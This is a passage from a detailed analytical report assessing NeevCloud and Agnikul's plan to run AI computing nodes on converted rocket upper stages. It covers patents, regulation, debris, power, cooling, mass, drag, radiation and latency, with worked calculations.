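One of POEM-4's payloads was MOI-TD, a small AI laboratory built by TakeMe2Space, a start-up in Hyderabad. ISRO's *POEM-4 in PSLV-C60 / SpaDeX Mission* (2024), published a week before launch, describes its planned tests. Operators would upload three machine-learning models, run them in orbit and download the results. The unit would also use AI to identify when its camera could take sharp pictures of the Earth, by day and by night, and process the images as they came in. It would also test parts for future satellites, including flexible solar cells,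 a reaction wheel and an onboard computer.

ISRO later said that every payload worked, which implies that MOI-TD ran in orbit. But the statement gives no results for individual payloads, including the figures NeevCloud would most want: how quickly the models ran, how much power they used and how often they failed.

ORIOn would use the same general method. Another POEM-4 payload, from the Bengaluru company GalaxEye, was designed to turn 400 megabytes of raw radar data into an image file of less than 1.5 megabytes in under ten minutes, which would cut the data sent by radio to less than a two-hundredth of the original amount.

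MOI-TD was a demonstration and did not need to serve thousands of people at once. TakeMe2Space has since moved away from borrowed rocket stages. It plans to launch two 100 kg satellites of its own in 2028, according to Business Standard's *TakeMe2Space to fly India's first orbital data centre on Falcon 9* (2026).

### What Agnikul has patented

Agnikul often cites its patents as evidence that it has a new way to reuse an upper stage. The company statement in Metro Vaartha's *Agnikul rockets* calls them "central" to its reuse plans, and *Into the Blue* says patents held in India, the United States and Europe support the convertible stage planned for Mission-02.

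The narrower American patent, *Combined launch vehicle and satellite system* (Khadri and Ravichandran, 2025), describes a satellite built into the upper stage, with the propellant divided between sets of tanks. The engine empties the bottom set first. A clamp band or a gas-driven mechanism then releases the empty tanks and their pipes, and valves close the broken connections. The rocket coasts briefly while the engine switches to the next set. Once those tanks are empty, they drop away too, and the satellite is ready to enter its orbit.

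Dropping empty tanks saves weight, so the rocket can carry a heavier satellite or reach a higher orbit. The inventors calculated the gain for up to five separations and recommend the arrangement with two sets of tanks.

None of the patent's ten claims covers solar power, cooling, computing or keeping the stage working after launch. Agnikul may well have designs for all of these, but this patent doesn't protect them or show that they work. The patent also describes a stage that drops its tanks on the way up, whereas NeevCloud's press release says the upper stage stays in orbit, nozzle included. A stage could do both by dropping some tanks and keeping the rest, but the companies haven't explained how much of it would remain.

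The patents may also be less complete than the publicity suggests. Agnikul filed the Indian application for *A Combined Launch Vehicle and Satellite System* in December 2020, which fits Ravichandran's account that the company had the idea well before it met NeevCloud. But the file ends with a January 2024 notice about a hearing that March and contains no grant, though India may have granted the patent since. GreyB's *AgniKul Cosmos Patents* (2025) counts four filings in Europe but doesn't identify the inventions. It counts 51 patents and applications worldwide, in six families. Nine of the 51 had been granted.

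According to Voice&Data's *India’s Agnikul Cosmos joins reusable rocket race*, the 2024 test flight provided data for extending the upper stage's life. A two-minute suborbital flight could help with the autopilot and structure, but it couldn't show how a stage would survive in orbit.

### Is the shared hardware a global first?

Rockets have shared hardware with satellites before, though Ravichandran told Vishwakarma that sharing it with a data centre could be a global first. In the 1960s the American Agena upper stage often stayed attached to its payload and served as the body of the satellite. In 1970 NASA launched SERT II, a test of electric thrusters, on an Agena fitted with solar panels that produced about 1.5 kilowatts. Engineers were still running experiments on it in 1981.

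Rocket Lab's Photon is the closest commercial precedent. The company's Electron rocket has a small final stage that places satellites in their exact orbits. In August 2020, one of these stages released a customer's satellite and then operated as a Photon satellite called First Light. It had solar panels, pointing control and a radio, and used the same structure and propulsion for both jobs. Photon differs from Agnikul's plan mainly in size. Rocket Lab converts a compact extra stage and discards the larger one below it, while Agnikul wants to keep the main upper stage.

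Skyroot has also begun using a rocket stage after launch. In July 2026, Vikram-1 released two satellites and kept its other payloads on the upper stage for experiments, according to ISRO. The stage was in a 450 km orbit (Hindustan Times, *India becomes 3rd nation with private orbital launch after Vikram-1 success*, 2026). *India's First Private Orbital Rocket, Skyroot's Vikram-1 To Carry Multiple Test Payloads* (Pasham, 2026) lists a robotic arm from Cosmoserve and equipment from the German company DCubed among the cargo. Neither was one of the two satellites, so both presumably stayed on the stage. Skyroot therefore beat Agnikul to hosting payloads on a private Indian upper stage, though hosting a few experiments is much easier than running a data centre.

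Agnikul's patent cites an earlier version of the idea, an American patent from 2005. It describes a rocket guidance unit that stays with the payload and then controls it as a satellite, so the rocket and satellite don't need separate electronics.

Ravichandran's claim is stronger if it covers only data centres. The large American proposals use purpose-built satellites, and MOI-TD was an experiment on a shared platform. If Agnikul and NeevCloud succeed, they would probably be the first to sell AI computing from a converted rocket stage, and their node would have several times the power of any earlier one. In *Into the Blue*, Moin more modestly called extending the upper stage "territory that few teams globally have operated in".

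### Permission to launch and operate

Agnikul and NeevCloud need approval from several authorities. The main one is IN-SPACe, the Indian National Space Promotion and Authorisation Centre, which regulates private space activity. Under India's 2023 space policy, it authorises launches, satellite operations and planned re-entries. For Vikram-1, it also arranged access to ISRO's facilities and took part in the final readiness reviews.

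Agnikul went through this process for its 2024 flight, so one pilot should be manageable. Approving a whole constellation would be very different. The government told Parliament in August 2026 that it expected private Indian companies to make more than eight commercial launches over the next two years, according to IANS's *India's space sector sees 440 startups, 18 get IN-SPACe authorisations* (2026). NeevCloud's three-year plan would require about 400 launches in two years.

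Every satellite also needs radio frequencies that won't interfere with other users. A company's government has to file for these on its behalf with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates them. In India, the Department of Telecommunications handles this. The filing describes the orbits and frequencies, and other countries can object if they expect interference. For a large constellation, the operator usually has seven years to start using the frequencies, followed by deadlines for launching the rest of its satellites.

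If customers connect straight to the satellites, NeevCloud or a partner will also need a licence to offer satellite communications in India. Getting one can be slow. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, applied for its Indian licence in 2022 and received it in June 2025. A worldwide service would need permission in each country where it had users or ground stations. NeevCloud could avoid some of these approvals by connecting its satellites only to a few ground stations, but ships and remote border posts would then lose much of the benefit.

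The companies told Vishwakarma that the launch was subject to regulatory approvals, but didn't say which ones they had applied for. They may have applied without announcing it. By contrast, SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin have filed public applications with the American regulator for their orbital data centres, for up to a million, 88,000 and 51,600 satellites respectively.

### Debris rules

International rules on debris are mostly voluntary. Under guidelines from the main space agencies, including ISRO, operators should vent leftover propellant and remove objects from low Earth orbit within 25 years after their mission ends. The United States and the European Space Agency have adopted a five-year limit. ISRO wants all Indian missions, including private ones, to leave no debris by 2030, the year NeevCloud hopes to complete its network.

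International law gives the Indian government a reason to enforce these standards. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. For damage to another spacecraft, the country pays only if it was at fault. These rules also cover private launches, so India would be answerable for every NeevCloud node.

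Altitude will largely determine how difficult compliance is. POEM-3 and POEM-4 came down from 350 km in about three months without further help. A dead node at 1,200 km, the top of the range NeevCloud gave in Delhi, could stay in orbit for centuries. SERT II is still circling at about 1,000 km, more than half a century after launch. A satellite that has lost power or radio contact can't follow a command to steer itself down, but in a low orbit it would still come down on its own much sooner than in a high one.

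Drag is hard to predict even in a low orbit. In late January 2024, ISRO expected POEM-3 to stay up for about 73 more days, until early April, but it came down more than two weeks sooner. The upper atmosphere swells when the Sun is active, which increases drag. A node meant to last for years at this height would need to fire its thrusters regularly and keep enough propellant to control its descent at the end.

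### Does reuse turn debris into an asset?

Ravichandran told NDTV that rockets naturally leave upper stages in orbit, and that Agnikul's technology would turn them into "usable assets". This argument is reasonable when the launch is happening anyway, as it was for POEM, which gave researchers a platform without adding another large object to orbit because ISRO already had to launch its main satellites. CAPSS, an Indian defence think-tank, makes a similar case for reusing PSLV stages, although it regards this as a useful option until India can bring stages down under control or reuse whole rockets.

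The argument is weaker for ORIOn, because Agnikul would launch most of these rockets specifically to put nodes in orbit. If each node were an ordinary satellite on its own small rocket, 600 launches would leave 1,200 large objects in orbit, and combining each satellite with its rocket stage would halve that number. But if ordinary satellites went up on 38 LVM3 launches instead, the combined design would avoid only 38 spent stages, which the operator could bring down soon after launch.

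Conversion also keeps each stage in orbit longer. An empty stage at 350 km falls out of orbit within months, whereas a successful node would stay up for years, with large solar panels that debris could hit. A 1 kg fragment striking at 10 km/s carries 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kg of TNT. Unlike an abandoned stage, a working node with thrusters can dodge objects that radar has tracked.

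Every node would eventually have to re-enter the atmosphere, and at the replacement rate of 120 to 200 a year, one would do so roughly every two or three days. Most of the material would burn up, but dense metal parts such as engines can reach the ground. Space agencies commonly limit the chance of injuring someone to 1 in 10,000 for each re-entry. If every node only just met that limit, the chance of at least one injury would be about 1 to 2 percent a year. Agnikul could reduce this risk by aiming the nodes at empty ocean or designing the engine to break up.

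### Effects on the night sky

Orbital data centres can also interfere with astronomy because their solar panels and structures reflect sunlight. The most alarming estimates are for machines far larger than NeevCloud's. In *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, Marcy (2026) considers 5-gigawatt stations with panels 4 km on each side. They would look almost as wide as the Moon and shine about 100 times brighter than the brightest stars.

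A NeevCloud node would be much closer to a Starlink satellite. According to Marcy, current Starlink satellites have about 105 square metres of panels and a magnitude of 6 to 7.5. Higher magnitudes are fainter, and under a dark sky the naked eye can see objects as faint as about magnitude 6. Marcy assumes that brightness is proportional to panel area. On that assumption, a 15-kilowatt node with 44 square metres of panels would have a magnitude of about 7 to 8.5, too faint to see without binoculars. It could be brighter, because it might fly lower than Starlink satellites, which SpaceX also designs to reflect less light towards the ground.

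Telescopes would still pick up the nodes, mainly in the hour and a half after sunset and before sunrise, when the ground is dark but the satellites are in sunlight. If 600 nodes were spread evenly around the Earth, about eight would be within 1,500 km of any observer at any moment. This is a small addition to the thousands of Starlink satellites already in orbit. The larger 200-kilowatt nodes NeevCloud hopes to build later would each need nearly 590 square metres of solar panels and could reach magnitude 4 to 5.5, bright enough to see with the naked eye.

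## Power, heat, drag and radiation: calculation and laboratory tests

A NeevCloud node is physically possible. But with ordinary satellite parts, it would weigh nearly 500 kg, compared with the 300 to 350 kg the companies have announced, and on many orbits it would have to stop heavy computing for up to 36 minutes out of every 93. These figures come from textbook formulas and assume a node that draws 12.5 kilowatts, the middle of NeevCloud's range, in a circular orbit at 400 km.

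### What a 25-watt chip can run

The node would have about 25 watts for each of its 500 chips, so it would need something like Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones. Some versions of the Orin run on 10 to 25 watts. Nvidia's *Space Computing* names Jetson Orin and the larger IGX Thor as the leading hardware for computing in orbit today.

The main constraint on such a chip is memory. A 25-watt Orin module has up to 16 gigabytes and reads about 100 gigabytes a second. A language model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training) takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it fits. The chip has to read nearly all the parameters once to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. This limits it to about 25 tokens, or roughly 19 words, a second for a single user. Models of this size can translate, summarise and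 answer routine questions. Models that pick out ships or vehicles in pictures are much smaller and would run easily.

At the 10 million calls a day NeevCloud claims, each chip would have 4.3 seconds per call, enough to generate about 100 tokens, or a short paragraph. If the chips are idle whenever the node is in shadow, that falls to 2.6 seconds and 65 tokens. A chip can also process several requests at once, which raises its total output, so the claim is believable for small models and short answers.

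It is much less believable for the strongest models. These have up to a trillion parameters and take up perhaps 2 terabytes, according to Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*. A node's 500 chips could hold that much between them, but at least 125 would have to share one copy and exchange data for every token. Gaalema and colleagues chose fewer, larger chips for their design. In theory, its 16 processors of 1 kilowatt each could run a large language model for 32 sessions at once, each at 672 tokens a second, using only slightly more power than a NeevCloud node.

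NeevCloud hasn't publicly settled on a type of chip. Its website calls the nodes "GPU satellites", but Sen told the Indian outlet Inc42 that they would probably carry custom, radiation-hardened inference processors rather than general-purpose GPUs (*The Cloud Beyond The Clouds* (2026)). A custom chip on a modern manufacturing process usually takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop. Inc42's article reports NeevCloud's revenue as under $1 million, so the pilot, at least, will almost certainly have to use chips already on the market.

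### Panels, batteries and the night side

With cells that turn 28 percent of the 1,361 watts per square metre of sunlight into electricity, powering the node outside eclipse takes:

12,500 / (1,361 × 0.28) ≈ 33 m²

At 400 km, the Earth can block the Sun for 39 percent of each orbit, or 36 minutes. To keep computing through the eclipse, the node has to generate extra power on the sunlit side and store it. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability*, gives a formula for this that includes the energy lost in charging and discharging. With a battery that returns 90 percent of what goes in, the panels must produce:

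12.5 × [1 + 0.39 / (0.61 × 0.9)] ≈ 21.4 kW

That takes 56 square metres of cells. Both areas are for new panels that lose no power in the wiring. Turyshev, a physicist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows for losses of 5 to 12 percent in the power electronics and 5 to 25 percent from ageing. Values near the middle of those ranges raise the areas to about 42 and 72 square metres.

The battery would have to supply 12.5 kilowatts for 36 minutes, or 7.5 kilowatt-hours. As a check, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives 729 kilowatt-hours for a station with 100 times the load and a 35-minute eclipse. Spacecraft batteries store around 200 watt-hours per kilogram, but a node can't use all of that. Its battery would go through about 17,000 charging cycles in three years and 28,000 in five, and a lithium battery lasts that long only if each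 discharge is shallow. If the node uses half the charge each time, and the battery keeps 80 percent of its capacity to the end, each kilogram supplies 80 watt-hours. The battery would then weigh 94 kg, more than a quarter of the node's announced mass.

Agnikul's plan to switch to a low-power mode in eclipse avoids most of this weight. If the radio, controls and idle chips need 1 kilowatt in the dark, an 8 kg battery is enough, and the panels shrink to about 35 square metres. Ravichandran said in an agency interview carried by ThePrint that imaging satellites already work this way. But a satellite with an ordinary camera loses little by powering down in the dark, because it can't photograph unlit ground, while a computing service still has customers at night.

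The continuous service that the companies described to CRN Asia relies on sunlit nodes to take over from dark ones, but at night there may be no sunlit nodes nearby. A user on the ground can see a satellite at an altitude of 400 km only if it is above a point within about 2,200 km, and around midnight every satellite in that range may be in the Earth's shadow. In Delhi at the equinox, this would last from roughly nine in the evening until three in the morning. At midnight the nearest sunlit node would be almost 5,000 km away, over the Russian Arctic. The satellites could relay requests to it if NeevCloud's links between them work, but the round trip would take a signal about 33 milliseconds, over three times the network's 10-millisecond target. A border post using AI surveillance at night would get its worst service then, unless the nodes carry the larger panels and batteries.

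Some orbits avoid most eclipses. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swivels a tilted orbit. At 400 km and an inclination of about 97 degrees, which takes the satellite nearly over the poles, the orbit swivels once a year and so keeps roughly the same angle to the Sun. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, with the Sun always to one side. Google chose a dawn-dusk orbit for Project Suncatcher, its research into AI satellites, partly because it reduces the need for heavy batteries, as Beals (2025) explains in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. At 400 km, a satellite in such an orbit would still pass through shadow for nearly four months of the year, for up to 25 minutes per orbit.

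A dawn-dusk orbit would suit NeevCloud's power system but serve its customers poorly. Outside the polar regions, a satellite in this orbit passes overhead only around six in the morning and six in the evening. Google's researchers accept longer delays for some places on the ground in exchange for steady power (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). NeevCloud can't accept such delays as easily because, according to News9Live, it promises fast answers across 98 percent of the planet. Rockets launched from Sriharikota into a near-polar orbit also carry less payload, because they have to steer around Sri Lanka.

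### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which a radiator sheds at a rate given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power radiated, A the area of the surface and T its temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with an ideal one. A good radiator has an emissivity of about 0.9. At 300 K, or 27 °C, it gives off 413 watts per square metre, so 12.5 kilowatts needs:

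12,500 / 413 ≈ 30 m²

The node therefore needs almost as much radiator, on one face, as it needs solar panel.

Ravichandran told the agency that cooling is "much more efficient" in orbit because the hardware is exposed to temperatures near absolute zero. The cold sky helps only by sending almost no heat back to the radiator. A surface at 300 K gives off at most 459 watts per square metre, however cold its surroundings. On the ground, 18 litres of water a minute flowing through an ordinary hose would carry away all the node's heat while warming by 10 °C.

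The Earth also heats the radiators. It gives off infrared and reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that hits it, and at 400 km it fills much of the view. In the layout that Nani, the Agnikul engineer, described to NDTV, the radiators face away from the Sun. On an orbit that passes between the Earth and the Sun, they would point straight down at the Earth around local noon. If they absorb 15 percent of the sunlight that reaches them, they take in about 245 watts per square metre at that moment and shed a net 168. Over the sunlit part of the orbit, they absorb about a third of the heat they give off, which raises the radiator area needed from 30 to about 47 square metres.

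Agnikul could shrink the radiator to about 18 square metres by turning it edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth, so that it radiates from both faces. A hotter radiator could also be smaller, because the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 350 K (77 °C), a single face of 16 square metres would be enough, ignoring heat from the Earth. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow into it, and hotter chips waste more electricity and wear out sooner. Gaalema and colleagues estimate, from published figures for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, that raising the coolant from 35 to 60 °C increases the energy used per token by over 30 percent.

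A. K. Bhatt, a retired general who heads the Indian Space Association, an industry body, told Inc42 that the idea of easy cooling in orbit is a half-truth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* is more optimistic, finding radiative cooling "surprisingly manageable" and possibly cheaper than cooling on Earth. These positions are compatible. A radiator needs no water and can be simple, as Nani says, but it has to be large, and heat pipes or pumped fluid have to carry heat to it from 500 separate chips.

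### What the node would weigh

Turyshev collects published ranges for the mass of spacecraft parts. Solar arrays produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram, radiators weigh 2 to 10 kg per square metre, and the packaging and heat transport for the computers weigh 3 to 20 kg per kilowatt. The lightest case below uses the best end of each range, and 190 usable watt-hours per kilogram for the battery. The ordinary case assumes 100 watts per kilogram for the panels, 80 usable watt-hours per kilogram for the battery, 5 kg per square metre for the radiator and 8 kg per kilowatt for the computers. The panel figure is optimistic, since Gaalema and colleagues put existing satellites below 100 watts per kilogram, and the International Space Station's newest roll-out arrays at 61.5. The platform mass is the 100 kg figure that the companies gave Vishwakarma.

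| Mass in kg, for 12.5 kW | Computing in sunlight only, lightest parts | Sunlight only, ordinary parts | Computing through eclipse, lightest parts | Through eclipse, ordinary parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 80 | 132 | 130 | 214 |
| Battery | 3 | 8 | 39 | 94 |
| Radiator, 30 m² | 60 | 151 | 60 | 151 |
| Chips, boards and heat transport | 38 | 100 | 38 | 100 |
| Platform | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
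| Total | 281 | 491 | 367 | 659 |

The node meets its announced mass only if it idles in eclipse and every part is among the lightest available. That leaves only 20 to 70 kg for everything missing from the table, including thrusters, propellant, radiation shielding, extra panel area to allow for ageing, and extra radiator area for heat from the Earth. With ordinary parts, the node is at least 140 kg too heavy. The largest payload quoted for Agnibaan is 500 kg.

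Existing satellites suggest that the target is hard but possible to meet. At 350 kg, the node would weigh 28 kg per kilowatt. Based on power estimates by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, first-generation Starlink satellites weigh 37 kg per kilowatt, second-generation ones about 21 and OneWeb's almost 190. SpaceX reached 21 after building thousands of satellites, and Agnikul and NeevCloud would have to come close to that with their first production model. Turyshev estimates that large orbital data centres in sunny orbits would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. At that ratio, this node would weigh between 425 and 740 kg.

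A smaller pilot would be much easier. Supplying one kilowatt day and night takes about 4.5 square metres of panels, and would support 40 chips at 25 watts each or one data-centre GPU. With the ordinary parts, the panels weigh 17 kg, the battery 8 kg, the radiator 12 kg and the computers 8 kg, for a total of 45 kg excluding the platform. The pilot might fit the 100 kg limit Agnikul once planned for its first orbital flight if the platform could be cut to 55 kg.

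Other companies have also chosen this scale. Philip Johnston, chief executive of the American start-up Starcloud, said in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that the company's first satellite had about 1 kilowatt of power and five GPUs, and that calling it a data centre was "a stretch". TakeMe2Space plans to put Nvidia Thor GPUs and 100 terabytes of storage on each of its 100 kg satellites, according to Business Standard. A 1-kilowatt pilot would be a reasonable first test of Agnikul's platform, but it would not test the large folding panels and radiators of the production nodes.

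### Combining the panel, radiator and computer

To save mass, Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin propose a single flat panel with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and the computer between them. The radiator is a vapour chamber, a thin sealed box containing a little water. The water evaporates next to the hot chips, condenses across the cooler parts of the panel and seeps back through a mesh. This spreads the heat across the whole back face without pumps. The box also supports the solar cells, so they need no separate frame.

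Each panel is 1.7 metres square, less than 7 mm thick and provides 1 kilowatt for computing. Its estimated total weight is 3.1 kg per square metre, about half that of the Space Station's roll-out arrays, which only generate power. Because the radiator is so large for the heat it carries, the chips could run at about 40 °C. The full satellite would have around 16,000 panels, weigh 150 tonnes and deliver 112 kilowatts per tonne.

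At that density, 12.5 kilowatts of panels would weigh about 115 kg, including the computers. The platform and a small battery would bring the node to around 220 kg, well within the target. Sen told Inc42 that the chips would sit within the satellite's structure instead of in racks, which suggests that NeevCloud is considering a similar design.

The saving is still theoretical, because Gaalema and colleagues assume custom-made versions of nearly every component and their mass figures are design estimates. Their satellite also unrolls from a drum inside SpaceX's Starship, and the drum is 5 metres across, far too wide for Agnibaan. Agnikul could stack flat panels instead. Thirty-six panels of one square metre, each 10 mm thick including spacers, would make a stack 36 cm high.

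The orbit is a harder problem because the design depends on a dawn-dusk orbit at around 1,000 km. There, the back of the panel is edge-on to the Earth and absorbs only about 12 watts per square metre from it. On a 400 km orbit that passes between the Earth and the Sun, the back would face the ground around noon and absorb about 245 watts per square metre. Its temperature would rise from 35 °C to about 65 °C, and the chips would no longer have the cool conditions that make the design attractive.

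### Staying in orbit

There is still a trace of air at 400 km, and a node with large panels would hit a lot of it. The force is:

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × area

The density at 400 km varies several-fold with the Sun's activity. A typical value is 3 × 10⁻¹² kg per cubic metre, and the drag coefficient of a satellite is about 2.2. Panels that keep turning towards the Sun are sometimes face-on to the airflow and sometimes edge-on, so 35 square metres of panel presents about 22 on average:

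½ × 3 × 10⁻¹² × 7,670² × 2.2 × 22 ≈ 0.0043 newtons

That is less than the weight of a paper clip, but it never stops. For a circular orbit, the rate of descent is density × speed × distance from the Earth's centre × drag coefficient × area, divided by mass. A 350 kg node would lose:

3 × 10⁻¹² × 7,670 × 6,778,000 × 2.2 × 22 / 350 ≈ 0.022 m/s, or 1.9 km a day

Air density roughly doubles with every 40 km the node sinks, so without thrusters the node would burn up in about a month. The rocket stage may add some 300 kg that the companies don't count as payload. This extra mass would slow the descent to about 1 km a day and extend the lifetime to around two months. The International Space Station, which is far heavier for its size, loses about 2 km a month at a similar height.

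A short pilot could fly without thrusters. A 1-kilowatt version with small panels would last around two months at 400 km, within the one to three months Agnikul wants from its first flight. A production node has to counteract drag for three to five years. The mass of propellant it needs is the drag force multiplied by the time and divided by the thruster's exhaust speed.

| Propellant for three to five years | 400 km | 500 km |
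|---|---|---|
| Chemical thrusters, exhaust at 2.2 km/s | 180 to 310 kg | 30 to 50 kg |
| Electric thrusters, exhaust at 15 km/s | 27 to 45 kg | 4 to 7 kg |

Electric thrusters, which use solar power to accelerate a gas, would work at 400 km. Chemical thrusters are not viable there because their propellant could weigh nearly as much as the node. Gaalema and colleagues plan to use small Hall thrusters that each produce 0.039 newtons of thrust, about nine times the drag on a NeevCloud node. One of them could keep the node in orbit by firing about a ninth of the time.

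At 350 km, the bottom of the companies' range, the air is more than twice as dense as at 400 km, and an unpowered 350 kg node would come down in less than two weeks. At 500 km it would stay up for more than half a year. The top of the range is better for a node with large panels, even though Agnibaan can carry less there. Flying in the late 2020s should also help, because solar activity peaked around 2024 and should be low around 2030.

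### Radiation

Radiation harms chips in two ways. Over months and years, the accumulated dose degrades the transistors until part of the chip fails. A single fast particle can flip a bit of memory or upset a calculation at any time, usually without lasting damage. Engineers measure dose in rads, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram.

Google has published the most relevant test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Trillium, the sixth generation of Google's TPU AI processor, and its AMD server in a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons at a cyclotron in Davis, California. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and its stacked memory. The chip ran memory tests, heavy arithmetic and a complete AI model of the type behind chatbots, all at full power. The researchers expected a dose of 150 rads a year in a dawn-dusk orbit behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium, or 750 rads over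 five years.

The memory showed signs of wear first, at 2,000 rads, almost three times the expected five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose any one chip received, and the researchers found no permanent failure caused by accumulated dose. Beals, one of the researchers, called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard".

Temporary errors were more common. The AI model produced a wrong result with no warning about once every 17 rads, and the memory suffered an error it could not correct about once every 44 rads. In orbit, one chip would make about nine silent errors a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip giving one answer a second would get roughly one in 3 million wrong this way, which they consider probably acceptable for inference. If the 500 chips in a NeevCloud node were equally sensitive, the node would give about 12 silently wrong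 answers a day out of 10 million. That hardly matters for a chatbot, but for border surveillance or medical use NeevCloud would want to run important requests twice and compare the results.

These results are encouraging for commercial chips generally, but they may not apply to the chips NeevCloud buys. A chip's sensitivity to radiation depends on how it is made, how its memory works and which errors it can correct. Protons are also only part of the radiation in space. Cosmic rays include heavier particles that can trigger a latch-up, a short circuit that can destroy a chip unless the power is cut quickly.

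Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, tested a much smaller AI processor, closer in scale to a 25-watt chip, while it ran an image-recognition model with no protection against errors. They recorded loss of service and wrong outputs without any warning: the program was running, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal. All nine faults began under a wide beam that also hit the memory and other parts of the board, and none under a narrow beam aimed at the processor. The wide-beam runs also differed from the narrow-beam runs in order and dose, so the test can't show that the memory was responsible, but it shows why testing the processor alone may not be enough.

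Sen's plan for radiation-hardened chips would reduce these risks. However, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower than commercial chips and several generations behind them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends using hardened parts for the functions that must not fail and commercial chips for the AI work, backed by error-correcting memory, saved progress and checks on the output. This mixture would fit NeevCloud's budget much better than 500 hardened processors.

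Shielding also adds mass. Aluminium 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a closed box 60 cm on each side would add 58 kg, nearly all the spare mass in the lightest version of the node. Radiation is considerably weaker at 400 km than at the altitude of about 650 km that Google assumed, so a thinner box might be enough in a lower orbit. At 1,200 km, the top of the range NeevCloud gave in Delhi, radiation is much stronger.

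Chips also fail for ordinary reasons, and nobody can replace them in orbit. As they fail, the panels and radiators that served them sit unused. Forethought estimates that an orbital data centre may need about 38 percent more of this supporting hardware over five years to compensate for this lost capacity.

The pilot could provide useful data on temporary errors. If it carried 40 chips as sensitive as Google's and they received the dose Google assumed, NeevCloud could detect about 90 silent errors in three months by checking the chips' answers against the same model on the ground. The pilot would provide little data on wear, because the chips would receive only a twentieth of a five-year dose. A proton beam on the ground, at the highest strength Google used, delivers the full five-year dose in 45 seconds.

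## Response time and coverage: would users get answers faster?

NeevCloud's satellites would not give noticeably faster answers to most people with an ordinary internet connection. An AI model usually takes far longer to write an answer than the signal takes to travel, and each satellite stays in range for only about three minutes. NeevCloud argues that answers from orbit would arrive sooner because most people live more than 200 milliseconds from an AI data centre, while a satellite overhead is much closer. It is right that the satellite is close, but the 200-millisecond figure is almost certainly wrong.

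### Do 80 percent of people live 200 milliseconds away?

The companies give no source for this claim. It is also hard to reconcile with Sen's statement to Computer Weekly that data centres on the ground usually have a delay of 100 to 200 ms.

Converting the delay to a distance shows how unlikely the claim is. Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, assume that a signal in optical fibre needs 7.3 microseconds for each kilometre between two places. That allows for cables half as long again as the direct route. In 200 ms, a signal could travel out and back over:

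0.2 / (2 × 0.0000073) ≈ 13,700 km

One data centre in Mumbai would be within that distance, 13,700 km, of everyone in Asia, Africa, Europe and Australia, more than 85 percent of humanity. If NeevCloud means 200 ms each way, the distance doubles to 27,400 km, enough to reach anywhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) assumes straighter cables and a fixed 20 ms for routing. Applying its rule in both directions gives a distance of 16,000 km for a 200 ms round trip.

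Real connections are often slower because of congestion, roundabout routes and poor mobile networks. *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025) gives typical round trips of 50 to 150 ms between users and cloud data centres, and over 200 ms for some connections between continents. Some people do wait 200 ms, usually because the service they use runs on another continent.

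That may be where NeevCloud's figure comes from. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) reports network delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for popular AI services, which companies such as OpenAI host in a few central locations, including the United States. Delhi is about 12,000 km from the data centres of northern Virginia, or 175 ms by Troch and colleagues' rule. A claim about the distance to the best-known American services would be much more believable than one about the nearest AI data centre.

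Even that version is out of date for India. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reports that Anthropic began running its models on Indian servers through Amazon's cloud in October 2026. OpenAI followed in November, starting with its GPT-6 Luna model for business customers, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to process API data, run AI inference locally for Indian companies* (2026). NVIDIA reports that the Indian cloud company Yotta has more than 20,000 of its Blackwell Ultra GPUs at campuses in Navi Mumbai, near Mumbai, and Greater Noida, near Delhi. Everyone on the Indian mainland lives within about 2,000 km of one of those campuses, a distance that takes 29 ms by fibre. Elsewhere, the internet company Cloudflare is adding GPUs to its worldwide network of data centres, according to its *AI inference locations*.

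Poor countries have far less computing power. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's rentable data-centre capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, and all other countries, including India, had the remaining 5 percent. Being closer to a satellite doesn't fix this shortage of machines, and the full network's 9 megawatts, spread over the whole planet, would add very little capacity.

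### What one node can reach

A dish on the ground needs a satellite to be well above the horizon, clear of buildings and trees. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AsterMind V1*, a simulation of AI services run from orbit, set the limit at 25 degrees. For a satellite at 400 km, the angle at the Earth's centre between the user and the point below the satellite can then be at most:

arccos(6,371 × cos 25° / 6,771) − 25° ≈ 6.5°

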